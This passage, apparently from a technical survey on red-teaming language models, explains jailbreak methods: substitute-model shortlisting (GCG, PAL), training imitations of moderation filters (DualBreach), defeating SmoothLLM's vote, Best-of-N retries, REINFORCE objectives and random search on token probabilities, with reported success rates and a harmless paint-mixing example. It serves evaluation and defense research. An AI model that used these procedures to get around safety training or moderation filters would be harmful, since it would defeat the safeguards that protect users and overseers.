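Pure transfer comes from research on images, where adversarial pictures for one classifier often fool another but rarely make it output a specific wrong label chosen by the attacker. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) reported that triggers for language models also transfer between models. The idea became famous in 2023, when Zou and colleagues used GCG to optimize suffixes on open Vicuna models and tried them on commercial ones. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and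 colleagues, 2024) reported that the attack worked in 46% of cases on GPT-4 and 66% on Google's Bard, but only 2% on Claude.

### Shortlisting candidates for the target

Hayase and colleagues observed that GCG needs the target's weights only to shortlist token swaps, not to choose among them by their exact loss. Since the gradient is a rough filter anyway, a substitute can do the shortlisting. Their attack tried to make a version of GPT-3.5 output given harmful strings word for word, with the open model Mistral 7B as the substitute:

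1. Fill a buffer with 128 prompts of 20 tokens. The best starting prompt simply repeats the desired string as often as it fits.
2. Take the best prompt in the buffer and make 8,192 variants, each with one token replaced at random.
3. Compute the loss of every variant on the substitute and keep the 32 with the lowest loss.
4. Query the target for its loss on these 32.
5. Put any variant that beats the worst prompt in the buffer in that prompt's place, and return to step 2.

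The target thus scores one variant in 256. The attack succeeded on 79.6% of 574 strings with a limit of 10 cents per string, and on 86.0% with a limit of 20 cents. The shortlist explains only part of this success, because the repeated string alone was enough in 28% of cases. When the researchers began with random tokens instead, they succeeded on only 2 of 20 strings.

A test on open models better isolates the substitute's contribution. With Vicuna 13B as the substitute and Vicuna 7B as the target, pure transfer produced none of the strings, while shortlisting produced 38.8%. When the substitute was identical to the target, the rate was 79.1%. The imperfect substitute therefore roughly halved the attack's success rate, but it was far more useful for ranking candidates than for finding a finished trigger. This difference is even clearer with Mistral 7B, which had no safety training. There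 were no refusals for a transferable trigger to overcome, yet the model could still rank variants for GPT-3.5.

*PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to jailbreaks, with Vicuna-7B as the substitute. It uses the substitute for gradients as well as for ranking candidates. In each step, the attack uses the gradient to find promising token swaps, samples 128 candidates from them, keeps the 32 with the lowest loss on the substitute, and selects the one with the lowest loss on the target. The search starts from a suffix already optimized on the substitute.

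Scoring even 32 candidates takes many calls if the service returns little information about its probabilities. Reading the probability of one chosen token could take two calls, and the typical target sentence had 18 tokens, so scoring 32 candidates in full could take 1,152 calls. At that rate, a limit of 25,000 calls would run out after 21 steps. *PAL* therefore drops a candidate as soon as the model's reply departs from the target sentence.

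On 50 harmful requests, *PAL* succeeded 78% and 70% of the time against two versions of GPT-3.5, and 48% of the time against Llama-2-7B, which was then unusually hard to jailbreak. A version that sampled candidates at random, without a substitute, succeeded 26% of the time against Llama-2-7B, but its estimated cost per jailbreak was \$0.60, compared with \$1.54 with the substitute.

Both attacks were aimed at targets that are now several generations old, and both needed score feedback that providers can withdraw. In March 2024, OpenAI changed the feature that had exposed the probabilities of arbitrary tokens. Hayase and colleagues say this made their attack much more expensive, and that a perplexity filter would catch their triggers unless the attacker adapted to it.

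### What a poor ranking costs

Suppose a step produces 512 candidates, GCG's standard batch, and the target scores only the 16 that the substitute ranks highest. This cuts the target's scoring by a factor of 32. How much the attacker loses depends on the rank correlation between the two models' losses, which is 1 if both rank the candidates identically and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. The table gives approximate values for losses that follow a joint normal distribution. The last column shows how many randomly chosen candidates the target would have to score to find one as good, on average.

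| Rank correlation | Chance that the target's best candidate is among the 16 | Equivalent number of random candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 512 |
| 0.8 | 82% | 450 |
| 0.5 | 37% | 180 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 45 |
| 0 | 3% | 16 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the shortlist misses the best candidate most of the time, but 16 evaluations are still about as effective as 180 evaluations of randomly chosen candidates. This is because the attacker only needs a good candidate at each step. At a correlation of 0, the shortlist is no better than random choice, and at a negative correlation it is worse.

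The attacker can measure the correlation during the attack. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, score a small random sample of each batch on both models and compute the rank correlation $\rho$ on that sample. The length of the shortlist is then

$$n = \frac{1-\rho}{2}\cdot\frac{B}{R}$$

where $B$ is the batch size and $R$ a constant. With $B=512$ and $R=8$, a correlation of 0.5 gives a shortlist of 16, and a correlation of 0 gives 32. The target also has to score the sample, so the real saving is smaller than the factor of 32 suggests. Zhao and colleagues recompute the correlation at every step because it can change a great deal from one suffix to the next.

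One experiment used a substitute model to speed up GCG on models whose weights were available, so the target still supplied the gradients. Even GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, was a useful substitute for Llama-2-7B. The attack ran 3.5 times as fast and, in a comparison of settings, succeeded in 85% of cases, against 69% for ordinary GCG. One suggested explanation is that the added randomness helps the search. Success fell to 60% when the shortlist was made eight times shorter ($R=64$), and to 57% with Flan-T5, a worse substitute. These rates are probably too high because the judge only checked replies for phrases of refusal, but the same judge was used for all of them.

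A tester should also run the search without a substitute, because random search alone can work well. Hayase and colleagues built a version that used neither gradients nor a substitute and still beat the original GCG by about 30% on Vicuna 7B. Against OpenAI's moderation service, which returned a score for each category of harmful content, this version used 2,000 requests to find a single 20-token suffix that got 99.2% of unseen harmful strings past the filter.

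### Training a substitute for a guard classifier

There may be no public model that resembles a company's own filter, but a filter is easier to imitate than a chatbot because its answers are short. In *DualBreach*, Huang, Xiu and colleagues (2025) trained substitutes for the moderation services of OpenAI and Google. They selected a small but varied set of texts from five public datasets, including trivia questions and customer reviews, with 1,100 texts for OpenAI's 11 categories of harm and 1,600 for Google's 16. The real service labeled each text, and the substitute learned to predict the labels from an embedding of the text. If an attacker then optimizes 1,000 triggers on the substitute, the training adds an average of 1.1 queries per trigger for OpenAI and 1.6 for Google.

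The attack in *DualBreach* first has a language model rewrite the harmful request as an innocent-looking scenario. It then adjusts the prompt, using gradients from the substitute model to lower the predicted harm score and gradients from an open chat model to make compliance more likely. Against GPT-4 protected by Llama Guard 3, *DualBreach* reports an average success rate of 93.67%, with 1.77 queries per success.

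This result doesn't test the trained substitutes, because Llama Guard 3 is an open model and the attack could use its real gradients. Gradients also don't explain most of the attack's success. With one attempt per prompt, the rewriting step alone succeeded on 54%, 68% and 47% of requests from three benchmarks, compared with 60%, 76% and 46% for the full attack.

Huang and colleagues checked the substitutes by comparing how many prompts each one let through with how many the real service did. On unmodified harmful requests, the OpenAI substitutes trained on 1,100 texts came within 10 percentage points of the real service's rate. However, the real service already let 86% to 99% of these requests through, so a substitute that approved everything would have done almost as well. Google's service let through 30% to 47%, whereas the substitutes for it let through 55% to 73%. The researchers suggest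 that the rates differ because Google doesn't publish a definite threshold. An attacker who relied on these substitutes would often stop optimizing too soon. Even equal rates wouldn't prove that a substitute is accurate, since two filters can each block half of all prompts and disagree about every one.

A better check would compare the substitute's decision with the hidden guard's on each prompt, and the prompts where they disagree would also make good training data. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) describes a similar method, which generates new prompts in the regions where the two diverge.

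As a defense, Huang and colleagues combined five guards into one. The combined guard blocked more attacks than Llama Guard 3 did, but still let through 74% to 100% of the *DualBreach* prompts.

### When triggers transfer

Adversarial triggers do not transfer to every model, although the success of GCG's suffixes on commercial chatbots led many to believe they were universal. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) optimized triggers on the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models that Zou and colleagues had used, then measured how much each trigger raised the share of harmful answers from 13 open models. Some triggers worked on other models, but the average increase was zero for Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B.

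These three models had gone through preference optimization, which trains a model on judgments of which answers are better. Models that had only learned to imitate example answers were much easier to attack. Choosing a close relative as the substitute didn't solve the problem either, since triggers for the 7B version of Llama-2-Chat failed on the 13B version and vice versa. Meade and colleagues did reproduce the transfer to GPT-3.5, but they saw little on GPT-4. They argue that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable triggers for the resistant models, but they don't claim that no such triggers exist.

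They also found that a substitute trained on a target's answers can be much easier to attack than the target. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B on conversations with replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The imitation refused harmful requests almost as consistently as the original: 0.2% of its answers across five benchmarks were harmful, compared with 0% for the original. But GCG broke the imitation within a few steps, while the original resisted. A trigger that defeats such a substitute may therefore be far too weak for the target.

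*PAL* optionally fine-tunes the substitute on the target's replies during the attack. This raised success on the two versions of GPT-3.5 from 78% to 84% and from 70% to 74%, but lowered it on Llama-2-7B from 48% to 42%. Each percentage is based on 50 requests, so each difference amounts to two or three requests. Fine-tuning also made every attack more expensive.

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) offers more encouraging evidence for trained substitutes. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models, sampled ten answers to each, and defined a prompt's strength on a model as the average score a judge gave that model's answers. To measure how similar two models are, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbors in each model's internal representations. The similarity is the number of neighbor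 pairs the two models share, divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. For example, if two models agree on 50 of the 100 neighbors of every prompt, their similarity is 50/150, or one third.

Strong jailbreaks transferred better than weak ones, and a jailbreak's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models were similar. Transfer was never weak between highly similar models, but it varied between dissimilar ones. Angell and colleagues then trained substitutes on the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixed with some of each substitute's own refusals. This made the substitutes more similar to the target, and attacks optimized on them transferred better than before. *PAL* had fine-tuned its substitute on replies to nearly identical prompts from a single search, which may be why it gained less.

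Transfer also depends on the type of trigger. A gibberish suffix exploits how one model responds to particular tokens, whereas a persuasive scenario relies on meaning, which models have more in common. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) found no notable loss when it moved multi-turn conversations from one model to another. Attackers can also transfer more than a finished prompt. The staged attack STACK has a transfer version, and a trained attacker model can be tried on new targets.

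### Reading a failed transfer

If a transferred trigger works, the target is vulnerable, no matter how poor the substitute was. A failure is harder to interpret. The trigger may have been weak to begin with. For example, Meade and colleagues optimized triggers directly on Llama-2-13B-Chat, and these raised the share of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. Or the substitute may have been too different from the target. No string attack transferred from Vicuna 13B worked on Vicuna 7B, but 38.8% succeeded once the attacker could also query Vicuna 7B.

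A failed transfer therefore shows only that these triggers from this substitute did not work. Resisting transfer has some value against attackers who can't query the target repeatedly, but Hayase and colleagues conclude from their results that defenses which only break transfer will not be effective. Evaluators should report how well each trigger worked on the substitute and how many independent runs they made, and then attack the target directly. Developers can also compute Angell and colleagues' similarity measure, but outsiders can't, because it requires the internal activations of both models. A failed transfer is more informative when the triggers worked well on the substitute and the substitute is highly similar to the target.

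A tester attacking a full pipeline must also find out which component stopped the trigger. Meade and colleagues drew few conclusions from their tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because they didn't know what filters or system prompts surrounded the models, or whether OpenAI had already patched them against such triggers. If an input filter blocks a trigger before the model reads it, the test doesn't show whether the model would have resisted it, and a reworded trigger that passes the filter may still succeed.

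## Averaging over random defenses and sampled answers

A trigger that fails once may succeed on the next try, because many pipelines make random choices. The toy pipeline does so in two places. Its rewriter may paraphrase the same question about mixing paint in different ways, and its sampler may answer the same paraphrase with "violet" or with the forbidden word. Leaving the filters aside, let $r$ stand for the defense's random choices, $x_r$ for the text that reaches the model after them, and $J(y)$ for the judge's verdict on the answer $y$, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The attacker wants a prompt $x$ with a high probability of success:

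$$p(x) = \mathbb{E}_{r}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim M(\cdot \mid x_r)}\,[J(y)]$$

The outer average is over the defense's random choices, and the inner average is over the model's sampled answers. A single run samples each only once, so it gives little information about $p(x)$.

### Expectation over transformation

An ordinary image classifier gives the same picture the same label every time, so only the outer average matters there. Suppose a defense rotates each picture by a random angle before classifying it. An attacker who follows the gradient at one angle may get a picture that fools the classifier at that angle and no other. *Expectation over transformation* instead raises the average loss over all transformations $t$ that the defense might draw from its distribution $T$. The gradient of this average is the average of the gradients, which the attacker estimates from $m$ draws:

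$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\ell(f(t(x)), c)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\nabla_x\, \ell(f(t(x)), c)\big] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_x\, \ell(f(t_j(x)), c)$$

The equality holds because the distribution of angles does not depend on the picture. The sum on the right is a Monte Carlo estimate that requires $m$ backward passes per step, and halving its typical error requires four times as many draws.

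An attacker facing a randomized classifier has to aim for a high average success rate, since a picture that fools the classifier once may have done so by chance. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) gives this as the reason AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, did badly against randomized classifiers even when combined with expectation over transformation.

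Averaging over too few random draws makes a defense look better than it is. According to *Stochastic Security* (2020), evaluators typically used 10 to 30 draws, and a fair test needs enough to approximate the classifier's true average output. In *DRIFT* (2025), going from 5 draws per step to 20 against a randomized image defense lowered the share of attacked images that the defense still classified correctly by 5.8 percentage points for the smallest perturbations and by about 19 for larger ones. For the largest perturbations, going from 10 draws to 20 lowered it by 6.3 points, so the attack had not leveled off at 10.

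### SmoothLLM and its vote

The best-known randomized defense for language models is *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023). It makes $N$ copies of a prompt, randomly changes a percentage of the characters in each, and gets the model's answer to every copy. A judge decides which answers are jailbreaks. If more than half are jailbreaks, SmoothLLM returns one of them. Otherwise it returns one of the harmless answers.

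The idea for SmoothLLM came from the fragility of GCG's suffixes. When Robey and colleagues randomly replaced 10% of a suffix's characters, the attack's success rate on Vicuna and Llama 2 fell below 1%. They report that SmoothLLM reduced the success rates of two other suffix attacks to near zero and withstood versions of GCG adapted to it, though these results come from the designers' own tests.

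The mathematical guarantee for random character edits assumes that a suffix is *k-unstable*, meaning that it works if fewer than $k$ of its characters change and fails otherwise. The chance that a randomly edited copy of the prompt disables the suffix then follows from how many edits are likely to land in it. An adaptive attacker looks for a trigger that breaks this assumption. A persuasive scenario in ordinary prose is a natural candidate, because a model can understand it despite typos. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes character edits as only moderately robust against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model writes the prompts, and proposes random rewrites that preserve the meaning instead.

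A copy passes if the model's answer to it is a jailbreak. With ten copies, the attack needs at least six passes to succeed. If each copy passes independently with probability 0.3, the attack succeeds about 5% of the time. At probability 0.6, it succeeds about 63% of the time. The vote therefore greatly reduces the success rate of unreliable triggers but has little effect on reliable ones.

The attacker has a reason to optimize the pass rate of single edited copies and ignore the vote until the end. At a pass rate of 0.1, the attacker wins fewer than two votes in 10,000, so almost all the verdicts are identical, but one copy in ten still succeeds. Anyone with the model's weights can make edited copies and measure the pass rate directly. Averaging gradients over the copies is more complicated because the edits change the tokens, as a paraphraser does. Scoring candidate triggers on edited copies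 avoids this problem.

### How many draws a comparison takes

Suppose the current trigger has a pass rate of 0.30 and a candidate has 0.35. To tell them apart at the usual standards (5% significance and 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference), the attacker needs about

$$n \approx (1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = 7.84 \cdot \frac{0.4375}{0.0025} \approx 1{,}370$$

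draws of each. At that rate, one GCG step with 512 candidates would take some 700,000 model calls. An attacker who sees only the vote's result has to distinguish a success rate of 4.7% from one of 9.5%. That takes about 450 submissions per candidate, and the defender runs the model ten times for each.

An attacker doesn't need such certainty at every step, because a wrong choice does little harm if most choices are right. The attacker can give every candidate a few draws, drop the worst and test the others further. But the winners' scores will then tend to be too high. If 512 candidates all have a true pass rate of 30% and each gets 20 draws, the luckiest will usually pass 12 or 13 times, for a measured rate of 60% or 65%. An evaluator should therefore measure the final trigger again on fresh draws.

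*Shared random draws* reduce the number of draws needed to compare two triggers. The attacker tests both triggers with the same random choices, such as which characters to replace and with which letters. Harsh edits that stop both triggers and mild edits that let both through don't affect the difference between them. If $d$ is the share of draws on which the two triggers have different outcomes, the numerator in the formula becomes $d-(p_2-p_1)^2$. In this example, independent draws give $d=0.44$ and the same 1,370 draws as before. If shared draws lower $d$ to 0.10, about 300 are enough.

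The technique requires control of the random choices, so it works on the attacker's own copy of the defense but normally not on a live service. It works better for character edits than for paraphrases. Even with the same random seed, a paraphraser may choose different first words for two prompts that differ in one word, after which the two texts diverge. If the attacker keeps the same draws for the whole search, the trigger may fit only those draws, so it makes sense to change them between steps.

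### Retrying until something works

Random noise makes it harder to find a good trigger, but it also gives a mediocre trigger more chances. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a trigger gets past SmoothLLM's vote 5% of the time, an attacker has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 submissions and about a 92% chance in 50. If the defense made the same random edits every time, resubmitting the prompt would change only the model's sampled answers, and if those were fixed too, every retry would produce the same result.

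Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. Randomized smoothing, the image defense that inspired SmoothLLM, adds noise to many copies of a picture and takes a vote on the label. Lucas and colleagues compared it with a version that used the same noise for every prediction. The randomized version was less robust against an attacker who kept resubmitting the same picture, even when each vote covered 100 copies.

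A fixed seed stops an attacker from getting new answers by repeating the same prompt, but the attacker can still change the prompt slightly each time. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) uses such changes as a complete attack. The attack randomly scrambles letters, changes capitalization and alters characters in the original request, then samples one answer. It starts again from the original request until a judge accepts an answer or the budget runs out. Each attempt is independent of the earlier ones, so the attack is a search with no optimization.

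With up to 10,000 attempts on each of 159 harmful requests, Best-of-N succeeded on 89% against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both models from 2024. Against Claude, it succeeded on 41% with 100 attempts, compared with 0.6% when each unmodified request was sent once. The random edits mattered more than the model's own sampling. With 500 attempts, the attack succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as resampling the unmodified request, depending on the model. Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model almost always gave its most probable answer, lowered success on text by between 0.7 and 27.7 percentage points.

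Hughes and colleagues resubmitted the winning prompts at the normal temperature, and the prompts worked again only about 30% of the time. A ten-copy vote would let such a prompt through in about 5% of submissions, even if the vote's own edits did not weaken the prompt further. Best-of-N would therefore need more attempts against a voting defense, but it could still succeed.

Because some requests are harder to break than others, the share of unbroken requests shrinks more slowly than it would if all were equally hard. With equal difficulty, it would shrink exponentially with the number of attempts, $N$. Suppose half the requests have a success probability of 0.1 per attempt and the other half 0.001. After 100 attempts, the attack has broken nearly all of the first half and about a tenth of the second, or about 55% overall. A calculation from the average probability would predict over 99%.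 Hughes and colleagues found that a power law, $-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$, described the slower growth of the attack success rate (ASR) well. Fitted to the first 1,000 attempts, it predicted the rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points on text.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026), however, finds that the success rate does not follow a clean power law. It attributes an apparent change of law at high $N$ to the limited size of the datasets. Contrary to the earlier result, it also finds that drawing several answers per prompt can use less compute than drawing one. Evaluators can still use such curves for rough planning, but should not rely on extrapolations far beyond the number of attempts they made.

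### A gradient through sampled answers

Best-of-N waits for lucky answers. An attacker with the model's weights can also change the prompt to make them more likely, but expectation over transformation doesn't provide the gradient. The distribution of angles didn't depend on the picture, whereas the distribution of answers does depend on the prompt, and answers are discrete. What changes smoothly is the probability $P(y \mid x)$ of each answer, once the attacker writes the prompt as a one-hot table. For a judge that gives each answer a reward $R(y)$,

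$$\nabla_x \sum_y P(y \mid x)\,R(y) = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla_x P(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_x \log P(y \mid x)\big]$$

The last step uses $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$. The result is the *score-function gradient*, also called REINFORCE after the algorithm. (The "score" is the derivative of the log-probability and is unrelated to a filter's score.) The attacker samples answers, computes the direction that would make each one more likely, and weights each direction by that answer's reward. The judge only has to return a number, so it can be a non-differentiable rule like the toy pipeline's check for six letters. The formula also works for a paraphraser whose weights the attacker has, with the paraphrase in place of $y$ and the model's average reward on that paraphrase in place of $R$. The same gradient can also train an attacker model by changing that model's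 weights instead of a prompt.

The estimate is exact on average but noisy. If the toy model says the forbidden word with probability 0.1, nine answers in ten earn a reward of 0 and contribute nothing. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from every reward can reduce this noise. The average stays the same because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0. A common choice of $b$ for each answer is the mean reward of the other answers in the batch. With one success among four answers, the success gets a weight of 1 and each refusal gets $-1/3$, so the update also moves the prompt away from refusals. With no success in the batch, all four weights are 0, so the estimated gradient is also 0.

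That last case is typical early in an attack on a well-trained model. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) deals with it by choosing most of the answers deliberately. Each batch has up to four: a seed, normally the standard phrase of compliance; one random sample; the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable token; and the most probable harmful answer found so far, if there is one. If all the answers are harmless, a small addition to the baseline pushes the prompt away from them.

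Ordinary GCG maximizes the probability of one fixed opening phrase. This can fail even when the phrase becomes likely. In one example, a model had a probability above 60% of beginning with the desired phrase but then continued harmlessly. The new objective adapts to whatever harmful answers the model is likely to give. With it, GCG's success rate rose from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B and from 32% to 56% on Llama 2 7B. The success rate of projected gradient descent rose less, from 57% to 69% on Llama 3 8B and from 17% to 22% on Llama 2 7B.

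The attack also did better against circuit breakers, a training method that disrupts a model's internal representations when an answer becomes harmful. Its success rate on a protected Llama 3 8B rose from 2% to 23%. The rate reached 50% when the attack used harmful answers from the unprotected model as seeds, but this figure covers only requests on which the attacker had already succeeded against the unprotected model.

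On Llama 3 8B, adding a random sample to the usual objective left the success rate at about 35%. Adding the harmful answers found so far raised it to 56%, and adding the most probable answer raised it to 73%. Better averaging therefore does not explain all of the improvement. The handpicked answers bias the gradient, but they also seem to be what makes it useful. The gradient may not even be essential, since random token swaps beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin when the attack used the new objective to choose among them.

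### Dividing a budget between optimizing and sampling

An attacker can use compute to improve a prompt or to sample more answers to it. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) found that most attacks use almost all their compute to improve the prompt. GCG generates a single answer at the end, which takes less than 0.01% of its compute. One GCG step uses the same compute as generating 92 more answers of 256 tokens, and one step with the REINFORCE objective uses the same compute as generating 392.

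Suppose an attacker has a budget of 500 answers and a prompt that succeeds once in 1,000 tries. Using the whole budget to sample answers gives a 39% chance of at least one success. By the figures above, five GCG steps use as much of the budget as 460 answers and leave 40, so they help only if they make each answer more than about 12 times as likely to succeed. They might well do that on a model that almost never complies, where sampling alone is hopeless, but probably not on one that complies every few tries.

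Beyer and colleagues stored every intermediate prompt from five attacks on four open models and sampled answers to them afterward, so they could compare many ways of dividing the same amount of compute between optimizing prompts and sampling answers. Sampling 100 to 200 answers took the least compute to match the harm achieved with the usual single answer, sometimes reducing the total by a factor of 100. At equal compute, sampling raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points. Sampling only at the end of the attack worked about as well as sampling throughout it.

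Success rates measured with one sampled answer differ enough from those measured with many to change which model looks safer. The table gives GCG's success rates after 250 steps with its usual objective.

| Model | One answer | 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover after a compliant opening | 4% | 52% |

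With one answer, Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1. With 50, it looks less safe.

Optimization mostly turned refusals into answers without making the answers more harmful. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently produced better prompts over time, so much of the other attacks' success may come from repeated tries. These results motivated a different objective, which makes the model's first token as unpredictable as possible and relies on sampling for the rest. On Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded in 84% of cases with 50 sampled answers, compared with 79% for the usual objective. Sampling 1,000 answers to the unmodified request succeeded in 65% of cases.

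These experiments used models below 10 billion parameters and measured attack effort in computing operations. The best split between optimization and sampling may be quite different on a live service, where the provider can see each request for a sampled answer but not optimization on a substitute model. Repeated sampling also gives the judge more chances to err. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successful attacks, the chance of at least one false success among 50 harmless answers is about 40%. For this reason, Hughes and colleagues read every answer that their classifier flagged. Beyer and colleagues relied on an automatic judge and checked it against human labels on part of the data.

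Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers appears in all three studies of sampled answers. The measured attack success rate is 2% for ordinary GCG with one answer, 11% for the same attack with 50 answers, 23% for GCG with the REINFORCE objective and one answer, and 52% for Best-of-N with up to 10,000 attempts. The judges and sets of requests differ, so these figures are only roughly comparable.

### Is randomness itself a defense?

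Designers of image defenses often hoped that noise would stop gradient attacks. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) attacked five randomized defenses that earlier researchers had broken with expectation over transformation, which averages gradients over many random draws at each step. They used only one draw per step, with more or smaller steps in most cases, and succeeded between 96.1% and 100% of the time. Breaking one defense took 200 gradient computations, compared with 30,000 in the original attack. An ordinary attack already averages over the noise across its steps, and these defenses were not random enough to require additional averaging.

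When a defense adds more randomness, developers train the model on the randomized inputs to keep it accurate. The better the model handles this noise, the less the noise changes its response to an attack. Gao and colleagues show, in a simple mathematical model, that a majority vote over many noisy copies of an input becomes equivalent to the undefended classifier.

Language models face the same tradeoff. SmoothLLM needs a model that understands damaged prompts, and such a model will also understand a damaged jailbreak that relies on meaning. But the edits do destroy a gibberish suffix, which has no meaning to preserve. SmoothLLM's protection against ordinary GCG thus comes from what the edits do to the suffix, not from their unpredictability. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) similarly concludes from an audio defense that randomness rarely helps a defense that has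 no principled reason to include it.

Some evidence suggests that noise helps a defense. The 2022 study of random transformations found substantial robustness on CIFAR-10, though little on a set of larger pictures. For defenses that clean pictures with a diffusion model, *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) found an average correlation of only 0.08 between the perturbations that attacks produced under different random draws. An attack averaged over some draws must therefore transfer to others, and it loses much of its effect. Lucas and colleagues tested one such defense with fixed noise and found that it classified 67% of attacked pictures correctly, compared with 88% for the random version. They stress that most of the robustness survived, but switching between just three noise patterns restored the rest. This suggests that the changing noise had hampered the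 attack, and averaging over three known patterns would take little compute.

Noise most clearly hinders attackers who must learn by querying the live system. *Exploring Non-additive Randomness on ViT against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) argues that averaging uses extra queries, which these attackers try to save. In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023), averaging 5 or 10 queries per measurement canceled part of the noise's effect, but the defense kept an advantage. In slides on the 2022 study, Gao also acknowledges that random defenses make black-box attacks harder.

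An attacker with a copy of the defense can average out the noise by running it repeatedly, which takes little extra computing time. Without a copy, the attacker has to send repeated queries to the provider, who can count and limit them. This limit also restricts retries. A trigger that passes SmoothLLM's vote 5% of the time has about a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in three submissions, but over 99% in a hundred.

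## Search guided by scores or by the model's replies

An attacker who has neither the weights nor a good substitute model can still send two slightly different inputs to the system and compare the results. For images, such comparisons are enough to estimate a gradient. The obvious method raises and then lowers each pixel value in turn. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), this takes $2D$ queries for an image with $D$ values, or 6,144 queries for one gradient on CIFAR-10.

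*Simultaneous perturbation* takes two queries, whatever the size of the picture. The attacker draws a vector $v$ whose entries are +1 or −1 at random, moves the whole picture a distance $\delta$ along $v$ and then the same distance against it, and computes

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\ell(x+\delta v)-\ell(x-\delta v)}{2\delta}\;v$$

Suppose a picture has two pixels and the true gradient is (3, 1). With $v=(1,1)$, the fraction is $3+1=4$ and the estimate is (4, 4). With $v=(1,-1)$, the fraction is $3-1=2$ and the estimate is (2, −2). The average of the two estimates is the true gradient, (3, 1). With thousands of pixels, a single estimate is nearly all noise, so attackers average many.

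In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues used simultaneous perturbation on image defenses whose gradients were missing or useless. A defense that compressed each picture as a JPEG before classifying it was right on 15% of pictures against attacks transferred from the undefended classifier, but on 0% against simultaneous perturbation. The accuracy of PixelDefend, which shifts each picture toward what a generative model considers likely, fell from 75% to 10%. The method needs no approximation of the defense because every query runs through the real one, and its finite steps can cross a rounding boundary even where the derivative is zero.

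The method adds little when gradients are intact. On a classifier trained with adversarial examples, it found an adversarial image that gradient descent had missed in only 0.2% of cases. Uesato and colleagues describe it as orders of magnitude less efficient than using true gradients.

### Why the estimate fails on text

The estimate requires the inputs $x+\delta v$ and $x-\delta v$, which don't exist for text because tokens can't change by small amounts and a deployed system doesn't accept embeddings. An attacker can swap one token for another and measure the effect exactly, but this reveals little about the thousands of other tokens that could go in the same place.

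*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), a later attack on images, does not need small steps. It starts by covering the picture with faint vertical stripes. In each round, it shifts the colors of a randomly placed square by the largest permitted amount and keeps the change only if the loss improves. The squares shrink over time, much as a gradient attack reduces its step size. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, the attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier attack that relied on scores alone. It also beat some attacks that used gradients and had full access to the model.

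This procedure is called *random search* and dates from 1963. It uses the score only to decide whether a change was an improvement, so gradient masking doesn't affect it. It also works with any reversible change, including word swaps.

### Random search on token probabilities

Three of the researchers behind Square Attack later applied random search to chat models. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, proceed as follows:

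1. Write a template by hand that wraps the request in instructions about how to answer, and append a suffix of 25 tokens.
2. Replace a few neighboring tokens at a random position in the suffix.
3. Send the prompt and read one number, the log-probability that the answer begins with a chosen word, such as "Sure".
4. Keep the replacement if this number went up. Otherwise, undo it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 up to 10,000 times. If the search gets stuck, restart it, up to 10 times.

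One restart was usually enough, and the starting suffix mattered more than the number of restarts. In what the researchers call *self-transfer*, the suffix found by searching on an easy request becomes the starting point for harder ones.

As a harmless example, suppose the toy pipeline has no rewriter and the service returns the log-probability (natural logarithm) that the answer begins with the forbidden word. Scores closer to zero are better for the attacker. The attacker asks what red and blue make and appends four filler words. All scores are invented.

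| Query | Filler words | Log-probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
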